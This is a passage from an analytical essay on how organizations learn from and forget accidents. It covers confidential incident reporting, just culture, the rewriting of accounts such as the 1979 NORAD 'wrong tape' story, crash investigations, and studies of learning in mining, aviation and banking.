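In the inequality, reporting in time lowers the penalty a pilot faces if somebody else noticed the mistake. The immunity is therefore worth most to a pilot who suspects that a controller saw the aircraft at the wrong altitude. A pilot who is sure that nobody noticed gains nothing from the immunity and reports out of goodwill, though confidentiality keeps the risk of reporting low. The database therefore probably contains too many events that someone else could have noticed and too few that only the reporter knew about.

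Filing a report on time does not guarantee immunity. The law firm Shackelford describes an airline-qualified pilot named Ricotta, who strayed from an assigned altitude of 11,000 feet and filed his report in time. The FAA suspended his certificate for 45 days anyway, and the National Transportation Safety Board upheld the suspension because he had not proved that the mistake was inadvertent. He had blamed his instruments, and only on appeal argued that he had misread them. One board member thought that the vast majority of such deviations were inadvertent, but said the pilot had missed a chance to learn from his error by blaming the equipment. A pilot who expects a hearing like this has a reason to deny the mistake, though the reporting system depends on pilots admitting mistakes. An aircraft engineer quoted by Reason complained that employees now had to be lawyers to work out whether it was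 safe to come forward.

The system received about 400 reports a month at the beginning and more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of more than 2.3 million reports and a usual monthly figure of over 10,000 now, although February 2026 brought only 8,846. Most of the recent reports come through airlines rather than straight from individuals. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, NASA expected 126,000 reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100, or 85%, from their own internal programs. The growth therefore partly reflects the fact that airlines now collect such reports themselves. Processing costs around $3 million a year, or about $24 per report.

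NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Railroads and hospitals have copied the idea, and some people have proposed similar systems for AI. But Reason cites a Swedish study of workplace accidents in which a new reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from workers but did not significantly reduce the accident rate. When the researchers also trained people to recognize and interpret incidents, injuries became 56% less severe, though no less frequent.

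### Denmark's change of law

Denmark comes closer to a before-and-after test. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported a mistake risked punishment. Parliament then made reporting compulsory and confidential. A controller who reported within 72 hours received immunity, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, alcohol or drugs. Failing to report became an offense, and so did breaching the confidentiality of a report. The law thus lowered $R$ and raised $S$.

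Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year of the new reporting system, compared with 15 the year before. This comparison exaggerates the system's effect, because the 980 included many minor events of a kind that controllers had hardly ever reported. Reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, are a better guide. They rose from an average of about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, which suggests that controllers had previously left roughly two out of three unreported, if the true number stayed the same.

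The threefold rise in the Danish figures within a year reflected more reporting, not more dangerous airspace. The figures do not show whether immunity or the new duty to report caused the rise, since both were introduced together. The duty alone would probably have had less effect, because controllers can ignore it when they think nobody noticed an incident.

### Just culture and its hard cases

Reason prefers a just culture, which still punishes recklessness and deliberate harm. He considers a "no-blame" culture neither feasible nor desirable. If a company excused everyone, even a mechanic who came to work drunk, the other mechanics would stop taking the policy seriously.

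To decide where an act belongs, Reason asks a series of questions. Did the person intend the harm? Had they taken alcohol or drugs? Did they knowingly break a safety procedure, and if so, was the procedure available, clear and workable? The next step is the substitution test, which he takes from Neil Johnston. Would someone else with the same training and experience have been likely to do the same thing in those circumstances? If so, blaming the individual achieves nothing. Reason thinks that 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless by these criteria. (This is a judgment from experience, not a measured share.)

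Suppose a nurse makes the same honest slip for the fifth time this year. James Reason would not blame her, but he would send her for training or perhaps suggest another job, since some people are more absent-minded than others. But five slips may be bad luck. If 100 equally careful nurses average two slips a year, about five of them will have five or more by chance. The hospital also knows only about reported slips, so the nurse with five may simply be the most honest. If she is moved off her ward after reporting them, she will feel punished, whatever the hospital calls the move, and her colleagues will notice.

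A shortcut that managers tolerated is harder to judge. Suppose mechanics have skipped a second inspection for years, their supervisor knows, and then a part fails. If the procedure was unworkable, Reason blames the system. If it was workable, his questions suggest possible recklessness, even though the mechanic would pass the substitution test because any other mechanic in the hangar would have skipped the inspection too. It seems unfair to punish the one whose part happened to fail. The supervisor had more power to end the practice and is more responsible for it. If the company wants the inspection done, it can announce that it will enforce the rule from Monday, and then check that mechanics comply. Reason adds that a shortcut can become so habitual that people no longer decide to take it, and then threatening them after the fact will have little effect.

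Reason's account of the 1988 rail disaster at Clapham Junction in London shows that someone can fail the substitution test and still deserve little blame. A technician had wired a signal box badly. A properly trained colleague would have done it differently, but this technician had largely taught himself, and nobody had supervised him well enough to correct his bad habits.

A concealed error involves two acts, the error and the concealment. A nurse who gives a double dose has made a slip, but if she then alters the chart, she acts deliberately, and a doctor may treat the patient on false information. A just culture can forgive the slip and punish the alteration. The ASRS follows a similar principle by protecting only people who report within 10 days. But someone who has missed the deadline has nothing left to gain by coming forward. Punishing people less for confessing late than for being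 discovered would preserve some incentive. The substitution test also makes the concealment harder to judge. On a ward where the manager humiliates people, most nurses might have hidden the error, which suggests that the manager is part of the cause.

### Deterrence and justice for victims

Critics object that without blame, people will take less care and victims will never see anyone held responsible. The first objection has some merit, because a surgeon who expects to be blamed for a mistake may well count the sponges a second time.

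Punishment mainly influences deliberate choices, however, so it does little to prevent slips. Reason also notes that punishing people long after the act generally breeds resentment without improving their behavior. A just culture reserves the threat of punishment for people who choose to take unjustified risks. Reason thinks dismissing the few habitual rule-breakers protects their colleagues, who are often the first people they endanger, and shows everyone else which behavior is unacceptable.

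For ordinary errors, the case for punishment depends on how much more careful the threat makes people and how much less they report. A hospital that protects its staff might have 100 errors a year and receive 60 reports. If punishment cut the errors to 80 and the reporting rate to 10%, the hospital would receive 8 reports. It would have 20 fewer errors but 52 fewer reports, so protection is better only if those 52 reports would each prevent, on average, at least about 0.4 errors a year. A report that leads to a clearer drug label may prevent dozens for as long as the label is in use, but many reports will prevent none. In February 2026, NASA issued one alert for about every 250 reports it received. The answer is likely to differ between a ward whose errors come from confusing equipment, where reports are valuable, and a job where errors come mostly from carelessness.

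Protecting staff from punishment does not require keeping secrets from victims. A hospital can tell a family what happened, apologize and pay compensation without disciplining the nurse. The ASRS avoids most of the conflict between immunity and victims' interests by excluding accidents, so its immunity mostly covers events in which nobody was hurt. It therefore offers the least to people involved in the worst events, and investigators have to get their accounts by other means.

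Some families will still want someone to be fired, and an explanation from the hospital may not satisfy them. It is not obvious that they should have to accept less justice so that future patients are safer. The best answer may be that punishing the last person to touch the equipment is often unjust too, particularly if the managers who chose it were never at risk of punishment.

### When the reporter is a company

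Companies face the same choice as the nurse. ESReDA reports that some firms' lawyers advise them not to set up a system for learning from incidents, or advise them to play down how well it works. After an accident, the police may seize the database and find that the managers "knew" about the danger. A written record makes an outsider more likely to discover the event, and it increases the damages if the company has done nothing about it.

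Suppose, again with invented figures, that a plant has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $500 million, and that an incriminating incident log would add $50 million in damages. Without the log, the expected cost is $10 million a year. With it, the expected cost is lower if the log helps cut the risk by about a tenth, to below 1.82% (10/550 ≈ 0.0182). The lawyers' advice is right only if the company would learn almost nothing from its incidents or would not act on what it learned. Lawyers see the cases in which a log was the plaintiff's best evidence, but they don't see the accidents that logs prevented.

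A regulator can remove part of the penalty for reporting. According to Prentice (1999) in *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*, the FAA announced in 1990 that it would waive fines for airlines. It now does so when a company discovers its own violation, promptly discloses it and corrects it. The agency sees fines as a way to get companies to comply, so it loses little by waiving one when the company has already complied.

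But the FAA can waive only its own penalties. It can't stop an injured passenger from suing or a customer from canceling a contract. If a supplier's part causes a crash, the supplier will want the official report to focus on the airline's maintenance, and the airline on the part.

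## How accounts of accidents are rewritten and forgotten

The supplier and the airline in that dispute both care about the official report because courts, insurers and engineers will rely on it for years. Reconstruction of history means shaping such an account to suit the people who give it, and it doesn't require anyone to lie. An airline can write a report that contains only true statements, describes a mechanic's mistake in detail, and leaves out that a manager had halved the number of mechanics.

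An account can also be wrong without anyone deliberately shaping it. First reports are often false because people write them in a hurry, from whatever they have heard. Honest authors correct them when better evidence arrives. If an author keeps repeating the first version after that, and it suits them, it has become a reconstruction.

Hindsight bias makes the path to an outcome look obvious to people who know the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a probability of about a third. Readers whom he had told that the British won put it at more than half. None of them had a stake in the war, so the bias doesn't depend on interests. It tends to make investigators too harsh on the people who were there, whereas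 an organization that shapes its own account is usually too lenient on itself. (It can still exploit the bias, because once an operator's mistake looks obvious, fewer people ask about the equipment.)

Organizations can also forget accidents without anyone meaning to, as people retire and someone clears out the filing cabinet. Harmless and embarrassing facts should then disappear at about the same rate, whereas people reconstructing an account lose the embarrassing facts first.

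### The false alarms of October 1962

When the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, its missile-warning radars all faced north. The Air Force hurriedly turned three other radars, at Moorestown in New Jersey, Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Alabama, toward the island. The official report on the operation mentioned no serious false warnings and recommended setting the system up again in any future superpower crisis.

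Sagan went beyond that report to the log books and unit histories, and interviewed people who had worked on the radars. The passages of his book quoted in *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) describe at least three false warnings during the crisis.

On October 26, radar crews at Moorestown saw a missile appear on their screens. It was an American Titan II on a test flight from Florida, but nobody had arranged to tell the crews about such launches, and they needed a few tense minutes to see that it was flying away from the United States. A colonel flew to Florida to explain the problem, and by the next day the test center had changed its procedure for announcing launches. Sagan counts this as rapid organizational learning, and no further alarms of that kind appear in the records.

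Two days later the Moorestown operators reported that a missile from Cuba was headed for Tampa. According to Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses*, they were running a test tape when a satellite rose over the horizon in the direction of Cuba. The radar at Laredo, which should have provided a second check, did not start operating until later that day. The third warning, also on October 28, came when operators noticed another satellite over Georgia and could not at first identify it.

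Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan on another source of trouble besides the radars, an Atlas missile that the Air Force launched from California at 4 a.m. on October 26. The test had been scheduled before the crisis, and political leaders in Washington did not know about it. Crews at the same base were putting nuclear warheads on the missiles at neighboring launch sites.

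The Air Force units that ran the emergency radars benefited from a report that mentioned no false alarms, since it made their improvised system look worth using again. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with Kenneth Waltz, Sagan explains that weapon operators often have different interests from their commanders, and field units from headquarters. Here their interests may have coincided, since neither would want a mistake recorded, the operator for his own sake and the commander for his program's.

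But a motive doesn't prove that anyone left the alarms out on purpose. The writers may honestly have thought that a scare of a few minutes was not "serious", especially when someone had fixed the cause within a day. Later readers, however, could not judge this because they didn't know about the alarms.

### The wrong tape of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack. The same warning appeared at the headquarters of the bomber force and at the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. Satellites and radars showed no missiles, and the alarm ended within minutes.

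After Pentagon briefings, newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow entered the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. In March 1980 he wrote to the head of the Air Force that he wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, but that stringent safeguards now ruled out a repetition.

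NORAD's computers produced three more false alerts in May and June. These seem to have had a different cause, so the commander had technically kept his word. This time officials blamed a 46-cent computer chip. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, wrote to President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark next to the sentence.

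The tape story also left out a budget decision. NORAD officials had recognized the danger of testing software on the computers that handled real warnings and had asked for a separate system, but they did not get one because of a lack of funds. Blaming a technician for loading the wrong tape makes training or discipline the remedy, and draws attention away from the people who refused the money for a separate system. The Pentagon provided that system after the alerts of June 1980.

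People should have learned the same lesson from the alarm at Moorestown in 1962, since in both cases a simulated attack got into a channel for real warnings. The other lesson of that week, about test launches, was easy to apply because the people who learned it only had to arrange some phone calls. Keeping simulations away from live equipment costs money, so somebody had to persuade a budget office. By 1979 NORAD's staff knew of the danger, but the false warnings of 1962 were virtually unknown. An official deciding on a second computer would have seen the risk as hypothetical, although the same kind of thing had already happened at the height of the Cuban crisis. Even if he had known, he might have refused, because people are good at finding differences between cases, and NORAD's computers in 1979 had little in common with an improvised radar post.

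Something did change after November 1979, since NORAD launched no fighters during the alerts of the following June. Officials such as Brown argued that human judgment would always stop a false alarm in time, and Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, uses a Senate report to reject the claim that such alarms nearly led to war. He may be right about how close the danger was. But engineers need to know what caused one false alarm to prevent the next, and the tape story did not help them find out.

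The critics' history also has problems. In a famous story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, learned at 3 a.m. that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way, and heard that the alarm was false a minute before he would have called the president. The National Security Archive dated this to November 9, 1979, and suspected that officials had kept the call from reporters. Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. Records that the archive later published in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* show that in October 1979 Brzezinski's assistant, William Odom, received an early-morning call about another false alarm, a supposed missile launch off Oregon, and described it to Brzezinski. Brzezinski may have merged several alarms in his memory. If so, *The New York Times* was right to report in 1979 that nobody had alerted the top officials, and at least this part of the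 supposed cover-up did not happen.

The tape story persists. Even the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has no stake in defending the Pentagon, still writes that a technician inserted the wrong tape and that new procedures then solved the problem. A technician's mistake is easier to remember than a test system failure that nobody could explain.

Reassuring accounts can also delay safety improvements. In September 1980 a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, after a technician dropped a tool that punctured a fuel tank. The American Scholar's *On the Brink* quotes the secretary of the Air Force telling the press afterward that the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate." Engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, were meanwhile trying to persuade the Pentagon to fit safer devices to its nuclear weapons, but senior Air Force officials resisted. The official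 position that the weapons were already safe made the engineers' case harder to make. Chatham House, a British research institute, reports that governments often play down nuclear accidents, and warns that incomplete accounts can produce "dangerous historical narratives" that prevent learning.

### How methods of investigation steer the findings

Investigators with no stake in the result can also produce a narrower account than their evidence supports. Galison, a historian of science, studied American air crash reports in *An Accident of History* because few past events have such good records. Investigators have the pilots' words on tape, data from the flight and almost unlimited money. He found that in their reports they trace causes outward to manufacturers, regulators and training, but also try to end at one action or one broken part.

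Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington in a snowstorm in January 1982 and hit a bridge, killing 78 people. Ice had probably blocked a sensor, so the main gauge for engine power read 2.04 when the true value was about 1.70. Snow and ice on the wings made the lack of power fatal. The National Transportation Safety Board found causes in many places. One of the deicing trucks had a nonstandard nozzle and sprayed fluid containing 18% glycol instead of 30%. The airline's manual discussed abandoning a takeoff only if one engine failed, and told pilots to look for differences between the two engines. On this flight both engines had the same fault and their gauges agreed.

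The board nevertheless blamed the captain for not abandoning the takeoff or calling for full power soon enough. Part of its evidence came from a simulator, in which pilots could save the aircraft by applying full power within about 15 seconds of takeoff. Those pilots presumably knew what was wrong with the plane, so the test had a built-in hindsight bias and measured what a captain could have done with the investigators' knowledge.

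The story of Flight 90 changed again when it was adapted for training. Airlines had begun to teach crews to speak up and to listen, and United's course material presented the accident as a case of a first officer who was not assertive enough. Robert Buck, a veteran airline pilot, disagreed. He thought the two men were trying to work out what their instruments meant, and he noted that the first officer was known to be assertive and would have said so if he had wanted to stop the takeoff. On the tape the first officer says "that's not right," then "maybe it is," and finally "I don't know," so he may simply have been unsure.

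People who take part in an accident investigation have a stake in its conclusions. In July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of United Flight 232 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crew steered with the throttles and saved 185 of the 296 people on board. A crack had been growing from a tiny flaw in the disk's titanium for about 18 years. The participants in the investigation agreed on most of these facts but disagreed about who was at fault.

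| Party | Where it placed the fault |
|---|---|
| General Electric, which made the engine | United's inspection of the disk, and the titanium from its supplier |
| United, which inspected the disk | Stresses that could have closed the crack, so that inspectors could not see it |
| The pilots' association | The regulator's assumption that such a failure was too improbable to design for |
| The NTSB majority | United's inspection |
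| Jim Burnett of the NTSB, dissenting | The engine maker, the aircraft maker and the regulator, equally |

None of the three interested parties named itself as a cause. Their accounts were not necessarily wrong, and the pilots rightly noted that the regulator had considered the failure of the hydraulic systems but not an engine that could destroy all of them at once.

Investigators from different countries can disagree in the same way. An ATR-72, a French-built airliner, crashed in icing conditions at Roselawn, Indiana, in October 1994. American investigators blamed the design, the manufacturer's failure to warn operators about how the aircraft behaved in freezing rain, and the French regulator. French investigators blamed the American crew for flying too long in conditions the manual ruled out, and also criticized the American regulator. Galison declines to say who was right.

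Since 1938, American law has required investigators to identify a "probable cause," which adds to the pressure to settle on a single cause. The phrase comes from the law on searches and warrants, where it means reasonable grounds for suspicion, well short of proof. Other countries have tried to move away from this approach. Australian reports have no probable cause section, and some French reports describe the mechanism of the accident and its wider context separately. Since 1994, international rules have also called for reports to include deeper systemic causes as well as immediate ones.

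Available remedies can also influence what investigators find. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden for *What You Find Is Not Always What You Fix* (2010). They found that many investigations stop at "preventable causes", the level at which a remedy is already available. Suppose a warehouse worker slips on a wet floor while carrying a box too heavy for one person. The company can buy rubber mats this month, but changing how it packs its goods would take a year, so the report gives the wet floor as the cause. After 50 such reports, all written in good faith, the company's database shows wet floors as the leading cause of injury and has no record of the heavy boxes, so the company buys more mats.

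### The sinking of the *Estonia*

The ferry *Estonia* sank in the Baltic on September 28, 1994, on its way from Tallinn to Stockholm, and 852 people died. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, a historical study of what four different actors learned from the disaster, separates two qualities of a lesson. A lesson is valid if people can use it to understand, predict and control events. It is reliable if it is public and stable and people share it. ("Reliable" has an unusual meaning here, since everybody can share a lesson that is false.)

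By these definitions, the 1962 log book entries were valid but not reliable, because hardly anyone knew of them. The 1979 tape story was reliable but only partly valid.

The sinking of the ferry *Estonia* led to a public dispute about its cause. A joint commission of Estonia, Finland and Sweden concluded in 1997 that the locks on the bow visor, the hinged section covering the car ramp, were too weak for the waves. The visor tore off and water flooded the car deck. The German shipyard that had built the ferry disagreed and blamed poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the ship. Some survivors and relatives suspected an explosion or a collision. Their distrust grew in 2005, when Sweden confirmed that the ferry had carried military equipment on two earlier voyages, and again in 2020, when filmmakers found an unreported hole in the hull. Investigators returned to the wreck and found no evidence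 of an explosion or a collision. They thought rocks on the seabed had made the hole.

In 1996 several northern European countries agreed on a stability standard that required ferries to stay upright with water on the car deck. This lesson was widely shared even though its supporters could not agree on whether the visor had come off because its locks were too weak or because they were badly maintained. Regulators did not have to settle that question first, since the lesson was valid in either case.

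The study found that most lessons from the sinking were only partly valid and partly reliable. More surprisingly, it argues that this is not a failure, because different actors consider different aspects of an event and the conflict between them is essential to learning. This fits the *Estonia* fairly well, since a shipyard has a strong incentive to look for bad maintenance and will probably find it if there was any. But the argument requires that each side can see the evidence and answer the others. In 1962 the radar operators had no public forum in which to contradict the official report, and nobody outside knew there was anything to dispute.

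### Forgetting without a motive

An organization can lose an accurate and widely shared lesson simply because time passes. Seventeen years separated the losses of Challenger and Columbia. If a tenth of an organization's staff leaves every year, regardless of how long they have been there, the share still present after 17 years is

$$0.9^{17} \approx 0.17.$$

Five out of six people would then know about the first accident only from training, documents or colleagues.

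Some practical knowledge may fade much faster. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that American shipyards in the Second World War retained about 75% of their production knowledge from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that learned nothing new would have kept about 3% after a year ($0.75^{12} \approx 0.03$). Peter Thompson reanalyzed the case and found much slower forgetting, so the 3% is probably too pessimistic. Shipbuilders also practiced their work every day, while a reactor crew may go a whole career without needing its most important emergency procedure.

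In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) found that drug companies alternate between learning from serious errors and forgetting them. After a serious error, a company focuses on safety. As time passes, its attention returns to other goals, such as developing new products, and it becomes more likely to make another serious error.

Years without an accident make safety cuts look harmless, as in the example of the plant that halved its maintenance. A manager can make such cuts without rewriting the history of the accident or even having heard of it.

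Chance alone can produce such swings in accident counts. Suppose a company has one serious error every ten years on average, entirely by chance. After an error it will probably have several good years, which look like learning, until another error makes it seem to have forgotten. To tell a real swing from luck, researchers need to see changes in what the company does, such as how much it spends on safety or how it tests its products.

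Some forgetting is useful. Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips, who studied hotels in Cuba, distinguish losing knowledge by accident from discarding it on purpose. A plant that kept every precaution it had ever adopted would have checklists for equipment it scrapped decades ago. It is hard to know which precautions are still needed, and a record of why each one was added would help. But if an accident was put down to a technician's carelessness, a later manager may drop the resulting precaution once that technician has left.

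### Selective and distorted histories

Every history is selective, and leaving things out does not by itself distort an account. The report on Flight 90 could also have covered the clerk who ordered the nozzle and the weather over the Atlantic, but it would have been no more useful. Omissions distort an account when they serve the interests of the people who wrote it, and there are ways to check whether they do.

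Missing evidence is one sign that an account has been rewritten, though records also disappear for innocent reasons. If a company can produce its logs for 95% of uneventful shifts but only half of the shifts with an accident, chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Investigators can't interview everyone, but if they spoke to all the managers and none of the operators, that choice probably affected their findings. Sagan asked the radar crews themselves, and so learned how they had felt when the Titan appeared on their screens.

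Another sign is that the causes always lie outside the author's own unit. A single report of this kind proves nothing, since somebody else may really have been at fault. A series is more informative. If a department's own work contributes to a fraction $c$ of the accidents it investigates, the chance that $n$ honest and independent reports in a row find no fault with it is

$$(1-c)^n.$$

With $c = 0.4$, an invented value, the chance is 60% for one report, 22% for three and 0.6% for ten. Nobody knows the true value of $c$, but an outside team could estimate it by reinvestigating a few of the accidents. The test can also be applied to a department that always blames the same supplier, or a regulator that always finds pilot error.

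Investigators returned to the wreck of the *Estonia* after new evidence revealed a hole that the commission's account had not described. Pentagon officials learned that nobody could reproduce the failure of November 1979, but the public kept hearing that a tape had caused it.

All these checks require access to the evidence behind the account. Galison could question the NTSB's conclusions because American law makes the board's background files public, sometimes thousands of pages for one crash. Burnett's dissent appears in the same report as the finding he disagreed with. The public could not see the Moorestown log books for decades, and Sagan's book came out 31 years after the false alarms.

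## Whether organizations learn despite these barriers

Sagan collected the false alarms of 1962 as evidence for a general argument that organizations learn little from their accidents. In outline, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Accidents and near misses give ambiguous feedback, which people can interpret in more than one way.
2. The people who interpret it have interests of their own in the answer.
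3. Reports are often incomplete or false, because an honest one can bring blame.
4. Secrecy keeps units and firms from learning each other's lessons.
5. Therefore, organizations can learn from accidents only to a severely limited extent.

All four premises are true of some organizations, and together they make it likely that lessons get lost. But they don't establish how large the losses are, and the word "severely" in the conclusion depends on that. The losses multiply, as they do along the chain from event to changed practice. If each of the four problems destroyed 20% of the lessons that reached it, 41% would survive, but if each destroyed 60%, fewer than 3% would. Both cases fit the premises, but only the second fits the conclusion.

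### How well the premises hold

Feedback is less ambiguous when there is more of it. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reports that the nine largest US airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents each per year between 1986 and 1996. Most of these accidents were minor, such as a flight attendant hurt in turbulence. With 18 serious incidents a year, an airline could probably tell within a couple of years whether it had halved its risk. It would learn almost nothing from its count of fatal accidents, since the industry had about one for every three million flights. The crews of the 1962 missile-warning radars had even fewer events to learn from.

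Everyone who interprets an accident has interests, but these don't always favor a false answer. An airline's chief executive may want the report to blame a supplier, but also badly want to avoid another crash. After United Flight 232, the engine maker, the airline and the pilots each had a reason to look for causes that the others left out. Interests distort the findings most when one party controls all the evidence, as the Air Force did in 1962.

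Faulty reports are common, if executives are right about their own companies. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) quotes Amy Edmondson, who asked executives about failures in their organizations. They usually said that 2% to 5% deserved blame but that 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. These are guesses, but the gap is large enough to make many people keep quiet. Their silence threatens learning from near misses much more than from crashes, because nobody can leave a crash out of the records.

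Secrecy varies most between industries. Perrow himself suggested in 1994 that airlines might have relatively few serious accidents partly because information about errors spreads efficiently among them. But airlines do not always act on that information. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995. Investigators of the Air France Concorde crash in 2000 found that Air France had not made them.

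Sagan's argument is therefore much stronger for nuclear weapons than for airlines. Accident statistics can show whether airlines and other industries actually learn.

### Learning from one's own accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan studied US airlines from 1983 to 1997 and measured accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. They wanted to know whether airlines learn more from events with varied causes than from events with similar ones. Their measure of variety is

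$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all recorded causes that are of type $i$. An event with a single cause scores 0, and one with four different causes scores 1.39. They looked at each airline's previous three years and gave older events less weight.

Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer of them afterward. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within individual events was associated with 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, about a fifth of the average of 4.07. The same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer, or about two fifths of the average. The number of past events had much less effect, with five more lowering the rate by an estimated 5% or so.

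An executive told the researchers how variety among accidents can help. His airline had two within a year. In one, a pilot took off without deicing the plane. In the other, mechanics fixed an engine problem but forgot to replace some covers, and both engines lost their oil in flight. A manager who saw only the first accident might have disciplined the pilot and stopped there. After both, the airline looked for something they had in common and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had rushed both the pilot and the mechanics.

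The benefit went mainly to specialist airlines, which fly few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets learned more from the experience of others and from general improvements in technology. The study's main weakness is that variety across events is hard to separate from the number of events, since the two had a correlation of 0.82. Small airlines also make the rates erratic. A single event at an airline with about 850 departures would produce a rate of 117 per 100,000 departures, the highest in the data.

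The largest effect comes from coal mining. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) used federal records covering 20,864 American mines and 938 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2006. His university, BYU, reports that a fatal accident made another one at the same mine about 85% less likely over the next two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident lowered the risk of a fatal one by only 7%, for one year.

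Madsen's data could not show why mines lose what they learn from accidents, but he pointed out that 37% of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year. If every worker is equally likely to leave, about 10% of those present at an accident remain after five years ($0.63^5 \approx 0.10$).

The 85% figure is probably less precise than it looks. Madsen says that a given mine has a fatal accident about once every 250 years. At that rate, 938 mines would have had only seven or eight more fatal accidents in the following two years, and an 85% reduction leaves about one. Luck probably doesn't explain the difference, but a count of one is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 100%. (Mines that have accidents are probably larger or more dangerous than average, so the expected number may have been higher and the estimate more precise than this.) A mine that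 closes or cuts production after an accident will also have fewer accidents, so the result depends on how well the analysis accounts for that.

In *Failing to learn*, Madsen and Desai (2010) used data on orbital launches from 1957 to 2004 to compare how earlier failures and earlier successes affected whether a launch failed. They found that organizations learned more from failure than from success, and that knowledge gained from failure lasted longer. By contrast, Bennett and Snyder cite a study suggesting that heart surgeons may learn more from their own successes.

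### Learning from the accidents of others

Madsen also found that a fatal accident at one mine lowered the risk of another at any mine in the country by about 2.5% to 3%. This is much smaller than the 85% reduction at the mine that had the accident, but it applies to thousands of mines. The country had about 39 fatal accidents a year in this period, and 2.5% of that is about one accident. The mine that had the accident could expect only about 0.008 further fatal accidents over two years, so even an 85% reduction there prevents almost none. If both estimates are right, nearly all the benefit of learning from a mine disaster occurs at other mines, and keeping accidents secret within an industry does far more harm than individual mines failing to learn from their own.

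The effect on other mines grew stronger three or four years after an accident. According to BYU, the likely reason is heightened regulation, so some of the effect may not be learning by the mines.

*Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) examined the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. The further a railroad's accident rate was from the level it aspired to, in either direction, the less it learned from its own accidents and the more it learned from those of other railroads. A company far from its target apparently looks to others for ideas. But these were also years of deregulation and mergers, and a few very expensive wrecks can dominate a measure based on cost.

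Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, found that American commercial banks were more likely to survive after other banks and savings institutions had failed or nearly failed, and that local failures and near-failures helped the most. The surviving banks may have learned from the others' trouble, but a bank's failure also leaves its customers looking for another bank, so survivors nearby may have done better just because they gained deposits. A near-failure has less of this effect, since the troubled bank stays open.

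### What can look like learning

An unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose that many identical plants have two incidents a year on average, entirely by chance. In any year, about 14% of them will have four or more. Those plants average 4.5 incidents in their bad year and 2 in the next, so their incidents fall by more than half although nobody has changed anything. If head office sends a safety consultant to each of these plants after its bad year, the consultant will appear to have caused the fall.

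Regression to the mean can't explain Madsen's main result, because it would bring a mine back to its usual risk, not 85% below it. It also doesn't predict that the risk would rise again in later years.

Another problem is that better technology can look like learning. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in the early 1980s, and over those decades jets replaced most propeller airliners. An airline's total of past accidents can only go up, so if new equipment brings the accident rate down, the total and the rate will be correlated even if the airline has learned nothing. Haunschild and Sullivan checked for this by also comparing airlines within the same year, and their main results did not change. This comparison removes whatever affects all airlines equally, but not the advantage of an airline that can afford new planes sooner than its competitors.

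New regulation is harder to classify. If the government requires every mine to install better ventilation after an explosion, the other mines are in a sense learning vicariously. But the regulator worked out the lesson, and a mine manager may install the fans without knowing why they matter. *My Accident or Yours*, a later chapter by Dahlin and Baum, lists regulation as one of four ways for a company to learn from failure. The others are analyzing its own accidents, imitating how other companies responded to theirs, and adopting an outside investigator's recommendations after a particular accident. Which of these lowered the accident rate makes little difference to public safety, but it matters a good deal to a company that has no regulator and hopes to get the same result by itself.

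Many studies also have a statistical problem. They predict whether an attempt will fail from two running totals, the organization's past successes and its past failures. When Bennett and Snyder tested this method on random data in which nobody learned anything, the results regularly indicated learning.

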